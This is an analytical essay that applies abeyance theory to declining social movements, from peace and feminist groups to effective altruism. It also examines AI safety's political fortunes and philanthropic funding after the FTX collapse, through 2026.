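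Most of the surviving peace groups were smaller than before. Median membership fell from 1,500 to 1,000 among the larger groups and from 63 to 45 among the smaller ones. The smaller groups' median spending dropped from $6,250 to $2,800 a year, while the larger groups' rose from $85,000 to $110,700, perhaps because the poorest of the larger groups had closed. Their tactics also became milder, and the share that engaged in civil disobedience fell from 27 to 17 percent.

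In a 1995 article that Colwell and Bond summarize, Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo used the survey to determine which groups had not survived. Size, age and public legitimacy all affected whether a group survived. Small local groups needed a minimum of money and formal organization. National groups did better with a broad peace agenda and without affiliations that might discredit them, so devotion to one aim, as in the NWP, does not always help a group survive.

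Paid staff protected movement organizations less than one might expect. Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, notes that Edwards and Marullo found more deaths among small local peace groups that were moderately professionalized than among those that relied entirely on volunteers. They had predicted that professional groups would last longer. Kim also cites studies of poor people's, women's and ethnic organizations that found no significant link between paid staff and survival.

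Marullo and two other members of the survey team, Ron Pagnucco and Jackie Smith, found that the movement's message had become broader and more radical by 1992. They interpreted this as an effort to keep committed activists, who will accept a more complicated diagnosis of the problem than the general public. Like the NWP's culture, a message that suits veterans may do little to attract the recruits a movement needs to remobilize.

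Colwell and Bond expected the oldest organizations to preserve an infrastructure for the next surge. Four of them, including the American Friends Service Committee and the War Resisters League, had been at the centre of the peace movement since the First World War. Yet the previous surge, the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, had brought in many new groups. Only about a fifth of the groups in the 1988 survey dated from before 1970. Almost half of the larger groups and two thirds of the smaller ones had started since 1980. Veterans may have founded some of these newer groups, but founding dates alone can't show whether they did.

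Concern about nuclear weapons has revived more than once. David Meyer describes how atomic scientists organized to warn the public and lost much of their audience within a few years, when fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war. Later campaigns opposed nuclear tests and antiballistic missiles. Each of these campaigns was also responding to a new threat, so the pattern alone does not show how much the scientists' organizations contributed to them.

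### Movements that stayed small

The American Communist Party had a peak, a hostile period and a core, but no revival. After the repression of the early Cold War, it shrank to a small number of hardliners and never regained its earlier following. The Technocracy Movement, one of JWS's five cases, also survived without a revival.

Davenport's *How Social Movements Die* offers one reason a core may fail. It studies the Republic of New Afrika, a Black nationalist organization that wanted a separate state, and concludes that repression and internal problems make each other worse. A movement's leaders try to recruit, motivate and calm people based on what they expect the government to do, while the government tries to stop them. Taylor's theory treats hostility mainly as something a core can wait out, but Davenport's account suggests that a determined government can attack the trust and commitment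 the core needs to do so.

Some movements fade without a hostile period. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas, quoted in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*, studied the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They found that many members of its main coalition, United for Peace and Justice, no longer wanted to focus on opposing war once a Democrat was in the White House. The campaign group MoveOn formally kept its antiwar positions but put its weight behind other causes. The ZNetwork reviewer dates the movement's big drop earlier, to 2007, when Democrats became more interested in electing a president. On either date, activists left as their political side was gaining power, so they did not need a refuge and Taylor's theory barely applies to them.

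### The cost of withdrawing from politics

Traci Sawyers and David Meyer objected in 1999 that movements in abeyance can lose fights they could have won. *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, an outline of an Australian research project from the ANU School of Politics & International Relations, summarizes their case. In the United States, some women's organizations had grown close to the state, while more radical ones had turned to cultural activities away from mainstream politics. Sawyers and Meyer thought this retreat led to losses in public policy, and that feminists could have mobilized successfully with a different strategy.

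Bloomington offers some support for their view. When local feminists campaigned for the ERA in 1972 and 1973, they had little chance of winning over Indiana's conservative legislature, and they lost. Some of them then worked through the Democratic Party and a local coalition to replace opposing legislators with candidates who promised to vote for the amendment, and Indiana ratified it in 1977. They would have missed this opportunity if they had treated the hostile climate as fixed.

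A defender of Taylor can reply that groups often leave politics because political work has stopped producing results. Missed opportunities are also easier to identify afterwards than at the time, and nobody can test whether a different strategy would have worked in the 1980s. A better reply is that groups in abeyance can stay politically active. The NWP lobbied Congress every year and had a proposal ready when the civil rights bill came up in 1964. The objection is therefore strongest against groups that preserve friendships and identity but stop making demands, because they may keep a movement's members together while its repertoire goes out of use.

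### In abeyance, absorbed or over?

Scholars of British and Australian feminism have disagreed about what happened to those movements after the marches ended. Paul Bagguley's 2002 article, "Contemporary British feminism: A social movement in abeyance?", used reports in *The Times* to follow the movement's rise and fall. Press reports can miss work that doesn't involve public protest. In 1976, members of Australia's Women's Electoral Lobby complained that the media had declared the movement over because women were no longer in the streets with placards, although their influence on policy was just beginning. West Germany's women's movement had many groups but the lowest proportion of protest events among five movements in one comparison.

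ANU School of Politics & International Relations gives several rival explanations for why a movement goes quiet. Intense activism may burn out because the emotions behind it do not last. A successful movement may change form, as when feminists run refuges or take government jobs. People may stop believing that they share an identity or can achieve anything together. Taylor's explanation is that friendships and shared values may sustain a smaller group until conditions improve.

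Different evidence would support each of these explanations. If a movement has burned out, its former activists should be inactive even when they have good opportunities to act. If institutions have absorbed it, the activists should still be active, with salaries and budgets that do not depend on the movement. A loss of shared identity should appear in how people describe themselves. Abeyance requires people who still see themselves as part of a movement and still challenge those in power. More than one explanation can apply to the same movement, since some members may take government jobs while others stay in a small campaigning group.

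Absorption into institutions can also weaken the movement that protects its gains. Australian feminists entered government early and in unusual numbers, but their experience suggests that their gains there were precarious without a visible movement outside. In *Changing Political Opportunity*, a study of the American campaign against rape, Gornick and Meyer argue that a movement's success should be judged by both the policies it wins and its prospects for mobilizing again. The two can diverge, as they did on a small scale in Bloomington. About eight women formed the core of a rape crisis collective there, and each member usually covered at least one 24-hour shift a week. They eventually handed the service to the local shelter, which could run it more reliably. The town kept its rape crisis service but lost one of its most committed feminist groups.

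### The problem of studying revivals

Most researchers who study abeyance start with a movement that revived and look back for the people who kept it going. They will nearly always find some, because most movements leave a few loyal members behind. Suppose 100 movements decline, 80 of them keep a core of loyal members, and one in ten revives whether or not it has a core. Ten will revive, and eight of those will have a core. A researcher who studied only those ten might conclude that cores cause revivals, even though they make no difference in this example.

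*Movement Emergence and Success* criticizes the heavy reliance on single case studies of major movements. It describes a project that instead followed 20 communities where residents might have been expected to oppose a local development, whether or not they did. A comparable study of abeyance would begin with movements at the moment of decline and follow them all. It would need to be large. *Only the Bad Die Young* (Suttmoeller, Chermak and Freilich, 2022) reports that most groups in the American far right survive only for short periods. A historian who looks for old survivors will miss these groups. *Understanding the Death of Social Movement Organizations* (2014), the closing chapter of Davenport's book, says that recent discussion of how movements demobilize rests on little systematic scholarship.

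Case studies can still establish that a core made a particular contribution. Freeman's history of the word "sex" in the Civil Rights Act does this by tracing a request from the NWP to a congressman and then to a vote. Such a history cannot provide a success rate. The peace survey avoids part of the problem because it followed groups forward from 1988 and counted those that disbanded. But it covered only four years, and it measured the survival of organizations rather than the revival of their movement.

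### A four-part test

The work of Taylor and her critics suggests a test for new cases, though it doesn't supply a ready one. A movement in abeyance should have peaked earlier, then become less active during a hostile period while a core persisted. If abeyance also mattered for what came later, there should be a traceable transfer from that core to a later mobilization. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and any of them could be false.

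A movement had an earlier peak if it had broad participation and some influence before it declined. Figures for members, money, events or public support would refute the claim of a peak if they showed that the movement had never been larger than it was during its supposed abeyance. The Irish suffrage societies of the 1870s had no earlier peak, so they don't meet this condition no matter how devoted their members were.

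During the hostile period, a movement must both lose support or standing and become less active. This condition fails if activity holds steady or grows, or if it declines while the public and the authorities remain receptive. Counts of protests alone can't establish the condition, and neither can hostility towards the movement's name if people still welcome its proposals.

A movement's core persists only if some of the same people, funders or organizations keep pursuing the movement's aims throughout. The core can survive the closure of one organization, as the Bloomington NOW chapter shows. It has not persisted if the old activists have dispersed and newcomers with no connection to them are doing the work. Former activists in host organizations count as part of the core only if, like those Johsua describes, they still act together for the movement's aims.

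The hardest part to establish is a traceable transfer, meaning that particular people, money, plans or ideas went from the core to a later campaign and made a difference there. The claim fails if the campaign's founders had no contact with the core, as with the radical feminist groups that formed independently in 1967 and 1968. It also fails if the founders could easily have got the same help elsewhere.

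Supporters of a dormant movement can always say that its time has not yet come, so this part also needs a point at which it fails. The next time people mobilize widely around the movement's issue is a fairer point than a fixed number of years, which would be arbitrary. If they mobilize without using anything the core preserved, this part fails. Until then the result is undecided, and survival alone should not count as a pass.

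The earlier cases give mixed results:

| Case | Earlier peak | Hostile period with reduced activity | Persistent core | Traceable transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Woman's Party, 1945 to the 1960s | Yes | Yes, though most of its decline came earlier | Yes | Strong for the ERA and the Civil Rights Act, weak for the new movement's younger branch |
| LCR, 1980s and 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Members joined later protests, but their effect is unclear |
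| Bloomington feminists, mid-1980s to 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes, in loose networks and host organizations | To short campaigns only |
| Irish suffragists, 1870s to 1914 | No | No earlier level to fall from | Yes | Yes, alongside several other causes |
| American antiwar movement, after 2007 | Yes | Reduced activity without a hostile period | Unclear | Not shown |
| American Communist Party, after the early Cold War | Yes | Yes | Yes | The party did not revive |

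## After FTX, were conditions hostile to AI safety or only to effective altruism?

Effective altruism went through a hostile period after November 2022, though its activity fell only moderately. During the same months, AI safety was received more favorably than ever before. AI safety's political troubles began in 2024, became serious in 2025 and had little to do with FTX. Abeyance requires a core that carries a field through a hostile period, so it cannot explain how AI safety survived the months after the collapse, when the field faced no such period.

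### EA's numbers before and after the collapse

The Centre for Effective Altruism counted 2,870 attendances at its three EA Global conferences in 2024, down 30 percent from 4,102 in 2022. New pledges to Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to promise at least a tenth of their income to effective causes, also peaked in 2022.

| Indicator | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
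| EA Global attendances | 2,583 | 4,102 | 3,231* | 2,870 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 1,219 | 1,493 | about 600 | about 900 |
| Logged-in EA Forum users in an average month | 1,630 | 3,500 | 5,173* | no comparable figure |
| Respondents to the full EA Survey | no survey | 3,567 | no survey | 2,078 |
| Mean satisfaction with the EA community, out of 10 | no survey | 7.16 | 6.77 (small follow-up survey) | 7.11 |

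The asterisks mark projections from August 2023, which may be unreliable. The projection for that year's pledges was 831, but Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* later put the total at about 600.

The attendance figures count people once for each conference they attended, and 2,294 different people came in 2024. The 2024 total was still 11 percent higher than in 2021, a pandemic year. Applications are a better guide to demand, because the conferences are selective and venues have limited room. According to *EAG Bay Area*, an appeal for attendees from early 2025, applications had fallen two years in a row but were still more than double the number five years earlier.

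Forum use stopped growing in 2023. The table shows a higher annual average for 2023 because use rose so fast during 2022 that the average for that year was well below the autumn level. In October 2022 the forum had 143 percent more active users than a year before. In August 2023 it had about as many active users as in August 2022, and members were spending roughly as many hours on it as in April 2022.

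In a February 2026 review, CEA described 2023 and 2024 as years of moderate decline in engagement with most of its programmes. CEA had an incentive to make those years look weak because it was announcing a better 2025, but independent counts also show a decline. EA Global attendance fell by about 16 percent a year, slightly faster than the National Woman's Party lost general members after 1945, though the party's losses lasted much longer.

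The careers charity 80,000 Hours, a large EA organization, kept growing. It expected its newsletter list to grow from about 279,000 to 487,000 subscribers during 2023, and clicks on its job board to nearly double. It had kept up its advertising while other groups cut back.

### What members thought

The research organization Rethink Priorities was already running the 2022 EA Survey when FTX failed. In December it added questions about the crisis, which 1,312 people answered. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the EA community 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. Among the 951 who gave both ratings, 43 percent reported a fall, 53 percent no change and 4 percent a rise.

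Half a point is a larger difference than it sounds, because most people who answer such surveys are fairly satisfied and scores vary little. The other answers were worse, with 31 percent saying they had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures and 38 percent saying they were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. Only 25 percent said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's principles. Respondents doubted the people in charge more often than the ideas, and ideas are one of the things an abeyance structure has to preserve.

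The damage was also uneven. Respondents who gave high priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, reported fewer concerns about EA than those who favoured global poverty or mental health, and were less inclined to want a very different community. Among respondents, the part of EA closest to AI safety was therefore the least shaken.

A year later, *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported on a follow-up survey with 398 respondents. Mean satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. Some of that drop may come from recruitment, since people who arrived through the forum were less satisfied than those who answered an email to earlier participants. But satisfaction also fell by 0.41 points among respondents whom the researchers could match across both surveys, though the margin of error around that estimate extended almost to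 zero.

Thirty-one percent of the respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Only 6 percent had permanently stopped promoting them. Over the previous year, 39 percent had become less engaged and 29 percent more engaged.

By the 2024 EA Survey, satisfaction had returned to 7.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from 2022. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks, because the number of respondents had fallen by 42 percent and anyone who left in disgust was unlikely to respond. Responses can also fall for other reasons, such as less publicity for the survey, so the 42 percent doesn't measure how many people left.

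### What outsiders knew

Polls of American adults before and after the collapse found that few had heard of EA, and about 99 percent of those who had did not mention FTX. Attitudes among people who knew of EA remained positive and may have improved. Those who also knew about FTX were about one and a half standard deviations more negative, but so few people knew of both that this estimate is very uncertain.

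Interviews with university students between November 2022 and February 2023 gave similar results. Of the 233 students who had encountered EA, 13 (5.6 percent) brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. A student group organizer would eventually meet someone who associated EA with FTX, but most conversations would not focus on the fraud.

Open-ended questions like these probably undercount the damage, since someone can think less of EA because of FTX without mentioning FTX in a definition. The interviews also took place before Bankman-Fried's trial. Search data suggest a change in tone. By March 2023, Google searches for effective altruism had returned to their early 2022 volume, but the number of clearly negative searches among the 19 most common related ones rose from one in early 2022 to eight in the summer of 2023, including "effective altruism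 cult".

These polls did not look separately at the groups that mattered most to AI safety, such as policymakers, machine learning researchers and the Bay Area technology industry. People in those groups were much more likely to know about both EA and FTX, and so to be among the few with a very low opinion of EA. The polls can therefore rule out a general public backlash, but not hostility in the places where EA had influence.

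### How much of the decline FTX caused

The collapse of FTX damaged effective altruism's reputation and removed money that would have paid for conferences, travel and outreach. Only the damage to its reputation is hostility in Taylor's sense, since a popular movement can also run out of money.

Conference attendance is poor evidence of damaged reputation, because the organizers were cutting costs. CEA reduced the average cost per EA Global attendee from about $2,000 in 2023 to $1,600 in 2024 by dropping dinners, bargaining with venues and running fewer talks. It cut venue and catering spending at the London conference from $1.7 million to $800,000, yet attendance fell only from 1,500 to about 1,400. Cuts to travel grants probably affected attendance more. The organizers warned at one point that they might give out only about a tenth of the previous year's amount, and *EAG Bay Area* names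 reduced travel support as one likely reason for the fall in applications.

The evidence from pledges is mixed. Giving What We Can attributes its slower growth partly to slower growth in EA as a whole and partly to its own strategy, which did not focus on pledges until early 2024. It also skipped its usual pledge drive at the start of 2023. But even excluding January, new pledges were running about 70 percent below the previous year, and skipping the drive should not have reduced pledges so much for the rest of the year.

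The EA Newsletter's subscriber count shows the clearest change in trend. From June 2020 to November 2022, the newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month and shrank in only one month, by four people. From December 2022 to September 2023, it lost an average of 153 a month. High inflation and the fall in cryptocurrency prices had begun long before, so they don't explain the timing well. Reduced outreach explains it better, because any mailing list shrinks if new readers stop joining while old ones keep leaving at the usual rate.

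Interest in EA was also unusually high in the autumn of 2022, so some decline from that point would have followed even without FTX. MacAskill had published *What We Owe the Future* in August with a large publicity campaign, and monthly views of EA's main website rose from between 10,000 and 20,000 to about 50,000 in October. More bad news followed in early 2023, including reports of sexual misconduct, an old, offensive email by Nick Bostrom, and criticism of the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction in the follow-up survey, 13 percent named FTX as a very important one, and more named the way EA chooses its causes.

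FTX was probably the largest cause of EA's decline, since growth stopped so abruptly in so many places that November. The size of its reputational effect is unknown, because estimating it from these figures would require knowing how EA would have fared with less money and an undamaged reputation.

### The OpenAI board crisis

EA's second crisis concerned AI directly. On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

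Many in the technology industry blamed EA. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, called it the directors' religion and said its misapplication could have delayed the benefits of AI. On this view, people who feared AI had tried to wreck a successful company for the sake of a theory.

The evidence for that account is thin. The other two directors who voted for the dismissal, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, were not known as effective altruists, and the vote could not have succeeded without them. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But safety was not entirely absent, since Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

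Within EA, the OpenAI affair did much less damage than FTX. The follow-up survey began less than a month after the dismissal, yet only 4 percent of those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction called OpenAI a very important one. Outside EA, the affair may have mattered more. It associated the movement with a failed attempt to govern the best-known AI company, and two people with an interest in AI safety lost their seats on the board. It is the best example from these years of blame directed at EA spreading to AI safety.

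### AI safety's openings

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. People who worried about advanced AI had until then needed to persuade others that such systems might exist, but now anyone could try one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

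The one-sentence statement on extinction risk, organized by the Center for AI Safety, followed on May 30. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, fellow deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Effective altruists had made this argument for years with little official response. Now scientists and executives whom a government could hardly dismiss as a fringe supported it too.

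Public attention also shifted toward AI risk and away from effective altruism. By August 2023, Google searches for existential risk from AI were on course to rise by 269 percent that year, while searches for effective altruism were on course to fall by 21 percent, though effective altruism remained the more common search. Monthly views of Wikipedia's pages on AI safety and AI existential risk were set to triple, from about 9,000 to 28,000.

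Governments responded quickly. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the US government. Two days later Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which ended on November 2, the day Bankman-Fried was convicted. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes, government bodies to test advanced models.

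At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and several more countries agreed to set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. The European Union's AI Act, which includes duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, entered into force that August. Any damage EA's disgrace did to AI safety's reputation had not stopped governments from acting on the field's central concern.

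### The setbacks of 2024 and 2025

There were early signs of resistance. In October 2023 Politico reported on a fellowship programme, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed AI staff in congressional offices, and quoted critics who thought the programme steered lawmakers towards speculative risks and away from present harms. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control more capable future systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and said the company had put products ahead of safety.

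The first large legislative defeat came in California. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill passed both houses of the legislature over the opposition of OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how risky their uses were.

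President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Three weeks later, at the third international summit, in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain then renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

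Opponents also tried to stop the states from legislating. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In August, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI regulation. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By then the European Commission had proposed delaying some of the AI Act's main obligations.

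### The case that AI safety had no hostile period

A defender of this view can point to the field's progress since October 2022, when no government had an institute for testing advanced models and no American state had come close to regulating them for catastrophic risk. Although SB 1047 failed, it won majorities in both houses of the largest state's legislature, which a movement without standing would not have achieved.

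The defeat also didn't last long. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, written by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a related law, the RAISE Act, that December. The American and British institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names but continued to test models. Even the Trump administration, in its AI plan of July 2025, called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for evaluating the most advanced ones for national security threats.

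Public opinion gave politicians little reason to stop listening to AI safety advocates. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was 50 percent in June 2025. The question covers jobs and privacy as well as catastrophe, so it cannot measure support for AI safety in particular, but the figures show little sign of public hostility.

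### The case that 2024 and 2025 were hostile

Taylor's own case suggests a reply. The National Woman's Party won Senate votes on its amendment, but the Hayden rider made those votes worthless. A movement can therefore have allies and even win formal victories while those with the power to grant its main demands refuse.

On this reading, the US government's attitude matters more than that of most other bodies because the leading AI companies are American. In January 2025 it stopped treating AI safety as a goal and began treating much of it as an obstacle to growth. When officials renamed the institutes, they were signalling which arguments they would hear. People who came to Washington that year to ask for binding rules on catastrophic risk had a much smaller audience than in 2023 and faced opponents with far more money.

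The victories also look smaller on inspection. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do, and lacks the broader power to sue over unreasonable risk that made SB 1047 contentious. The 99 to 1 Senate vote owed much to governors, state attorneys general, child safety groups and musicians who wanted to keep state laws unrelated to extinction, so it isn't evidence that all 99 senators supported AI safety.

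This second case is persuasive for one part of the field, the campaign for binding federal rules in the United States, from January 2025 onwards. The SB 1047 veto alone is not enough evidence to date a hostile period from 2024, because one governor rejected one bill and signed its successor a year later. The case is much weaker for technical research, which depends more on money, computing power and access to models than on presidential support. It is also weak for work in the states and with the British institute, where officials were still acting on the field's advice. Hostility is also only half of the condition; activity must have fallen too.

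The two movements therefore faced hostility at different times and for different reasons. Hostility to EA began with the FTX scandal in November 2022 and was worst among people who knew the movement well. If AI safety had a hostile period at all, it began more than two years later, after a presidential election, and was mostly confined to federal politics. EA's bad reputation gave opponents an easy way to discredit people who warned about AI, as the OpenAI affair shows, but the new administration would have wanted to build AI quickly and beat China anyway.

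AI safety lost a major funder just as it gained an audience, so any core that kept the work alive in 2023 was not sheltering it from a hostile public or government. The National Woman's Party in the 1950s, by contrast, had wealthy patrons but hardly anyone willing to listen.

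## Who paid for AI safety work after FTX?

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety after FTX came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy. In 2023 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave most of the rest through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). AI companies and governments also spent a good deal, mainly on their own staff and on technical research. The philanthropic funders probably kept training programmes, independent researchers and small nonprofits going between 2023 and 2025. It is harder to show that they rescued the people who had lost FTX funding, because nobody seems to have published a record of what happened to them.

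### What the Future Fund promised and what it paid

Most of the FTX Future Fund's money went to causes other than AI safety. In a June 2022 update, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, totalling $20 million, or 15 percent of the money. Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million, and effective altruism itself $34 million. Some of the effective altruism money paid for student programmes that might have supplied AI safety with recruits, so $20 million is a low estimate of the field's stake. A later count from the fund's archived database put AI safety at about $32 million by August 2022, though this may include grants that the fund never fulfilled.

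The AI grants were mostly small. The fund had given more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Staff screened each proposal, usually within 72 hours. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, for a total of $11 million. One researcher received $37,500 to study AI safety, and a summer school for up to 100 students received as much as $490,000. The fund's collapse therefore hurt many individuals and new projects, few of which would have had reserves.

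*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a much larger sum, from a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organizations. Most of that was a single investment of about $500 million in Anthropic, not a grant for AI safety. Anthropic kept the money after the collapse, and in 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

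Nobody knows exactly how much the Future Fund left unpaid. By September 2022 its website listed about $160 million in direct grants, and regrantors had added about $32 million. The usual figure of $190 million is therefore the amount committed, not the amount paid. According to a press report from before the collapse, $90 million had actually gone through the fund. If both figures are right, as much as $100 million was still unpaid, depending on how much the fund paid in its last weeks. About $15 million of that would have been for AI safety if its share of the unpaid money matched its share of the grants in June. In their resignation statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the staff gave no total but warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor."

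Grantees who had already received their money could not be sure of keeping it. A bankruptcy estate can often reclaim payments made shortly before the filing, especially those from the last 90 days. The largest known repayment by an EA charity came from Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that its British and American arms had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019.

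All the settlement money came either from FTX or from a donor who had agreed to this use, so the projects could assure new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. Most of those projects built the EA community or gave career advice, so it would be wrong to count the whole $26.8 million as a loss to AI safety. But the settlement showed the risk of keeping so many projects in one legal entity, where a claim against one threatened all of them. Effective Ventures announced at the same time that it would turn them into independent organizations.

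### Grantees who lost their funding

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants. It honoured its existing commitments and made exceptions for urgent cases and for grantees whose work would otherwise suffer serious disruption. It then invited applications from Future Fund grantees in biosecurity, AI risk and EA community building, including those who had never received their money and those who wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* warned applicants that Open Philanthropy would judge them by its usual standard.

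That warning mattered because the Future Fund had set out to make unusual bets. Its staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. Open Philanthropy might have judged those grants differently. A grantee could therefore lose a promised grant in November and find that the only large funder left had never wanted to support the project.

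Smaller donors helped too. Nonlinear, a nonprofit that supports AI safety projects, offered emergency grants to Future Fund grantees for whom less than $10,000 would be a substantial help. The money came from its staff and from people who were earning to give. Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy told donors who could give six figures or more that they could contribute to its rescue effort or ask it to send them suitable applications.

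The only published total for the rescue is $753,162, which Open Philanthropy recommended for the career transitions of individual grantees. It recorded its grants to organizations separately and gave no total for those that had lost FTX money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists general support grants from Open Philanthropy in November 2022 of $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety.

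ARC had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation and said it would return the money because it belonged, morally if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. The Center for AI Safety had received about $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, and the estate later went to court for records of the payments. The timing of Open Philanthropy's grants to the two organizations, and the fact that ARC's grant matched the FTX sum, suggest that Open Philanthropy was replacing FTX money. But large grants usually take months to arrange, so it may have planned one or both before the collapse.

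If these were rescues, they made later work possible. The Center for AI Safety organized the statement on extinction risk six months later, and ARC's evaluation team became METR, whose tests of AI models are used by companies and governments. But two well-connected organizations are a poor sample of 262 grants. In a Reuters account reposted by Longterm Wiki, a researcher named Kettnaker described "a surreal moment" when distant news turned out to concern his own funding. Grant databases would not show whether someone in his position left the field for an ordinary job. No published list shows which grantees closed for lack of FTX money, so it would be a guess to claim either that the core saved most of them or that most of them closed.

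### Grants by funder and year

The surviving funders' totals are easier to find than the fate of FTX's grantees, but they do not count the same things.

| Funder | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving) | $80M | no comparable figure | about $46M | $168M | $351M | over $1B (forecast) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | no figure | about $7M | $33M | $41M | $35M | $64M |
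| Long-Term Future Fund | $5M–6M | $5M–6M | $5M–6M | $5M–6M | $1.2M | $0.7M (incomplete) |
| Longview Philanthropy | no figure | no figure | no figure | under $30M | over $60M | $200M (earlier target) |

Open Philanthropy's figures for 2021 and 2023 count grants for work on risks from advanced AI. Multi-year grants count in full in the year they were made, so the fall from $80 million to $46 million does not mean that grantees lost almost half their income. The later figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and count commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Some of those commitments are missing from its public database, so the jump between 2023 and 2024 is partly due to a change in counting. The later rise is real. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

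SFF's figure for 2022 covers only AI safety. Its figures for other years cover all its grants, most of which go to reducing existential risk from AI. About $30 million of the $33 million in 2023 went to AI safety. The totals from 2023 onward, and most of the figures for the two smaller funders, come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, updates regularly.

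The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals. Its figures cover all subjects, and the approximate ones probably understate 2022. The payout report *Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 grants totaling $12.16 million from January 2022 through April 2023, or about $9 million a year. The fund was busiest just when FTX's regrantors disappeared. It was not fully independent of the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40 percent of its money in 2022. By 2025 the fund was making only 20 grants a year. In August 2026 its parent body closed it and used about $0.9 million of the remaining money to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

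Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so its totals measure money it directed rather than money it owned. The 2024 figure is inferred from a staff member's remark that the 2025 total was more than double the previous year's. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (July 2026) reports that Longview's published total for AI rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Longview therefore cannot have directed very much to AI safety before 2024.

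Among the years with good figures, AI safety funding was lowest in 2023, when Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million. Open Philanthropy gave 57 percent of that and SFF 37 percent. The Future Fund had committed perhaps $32 million in about six months of 2022, so it had been on course to become one of the field's largest funders. Its loss left a gap, and nearly all the grant money that remained in 2023 came from the two fortunes behind Open Philanthropy and SFF.

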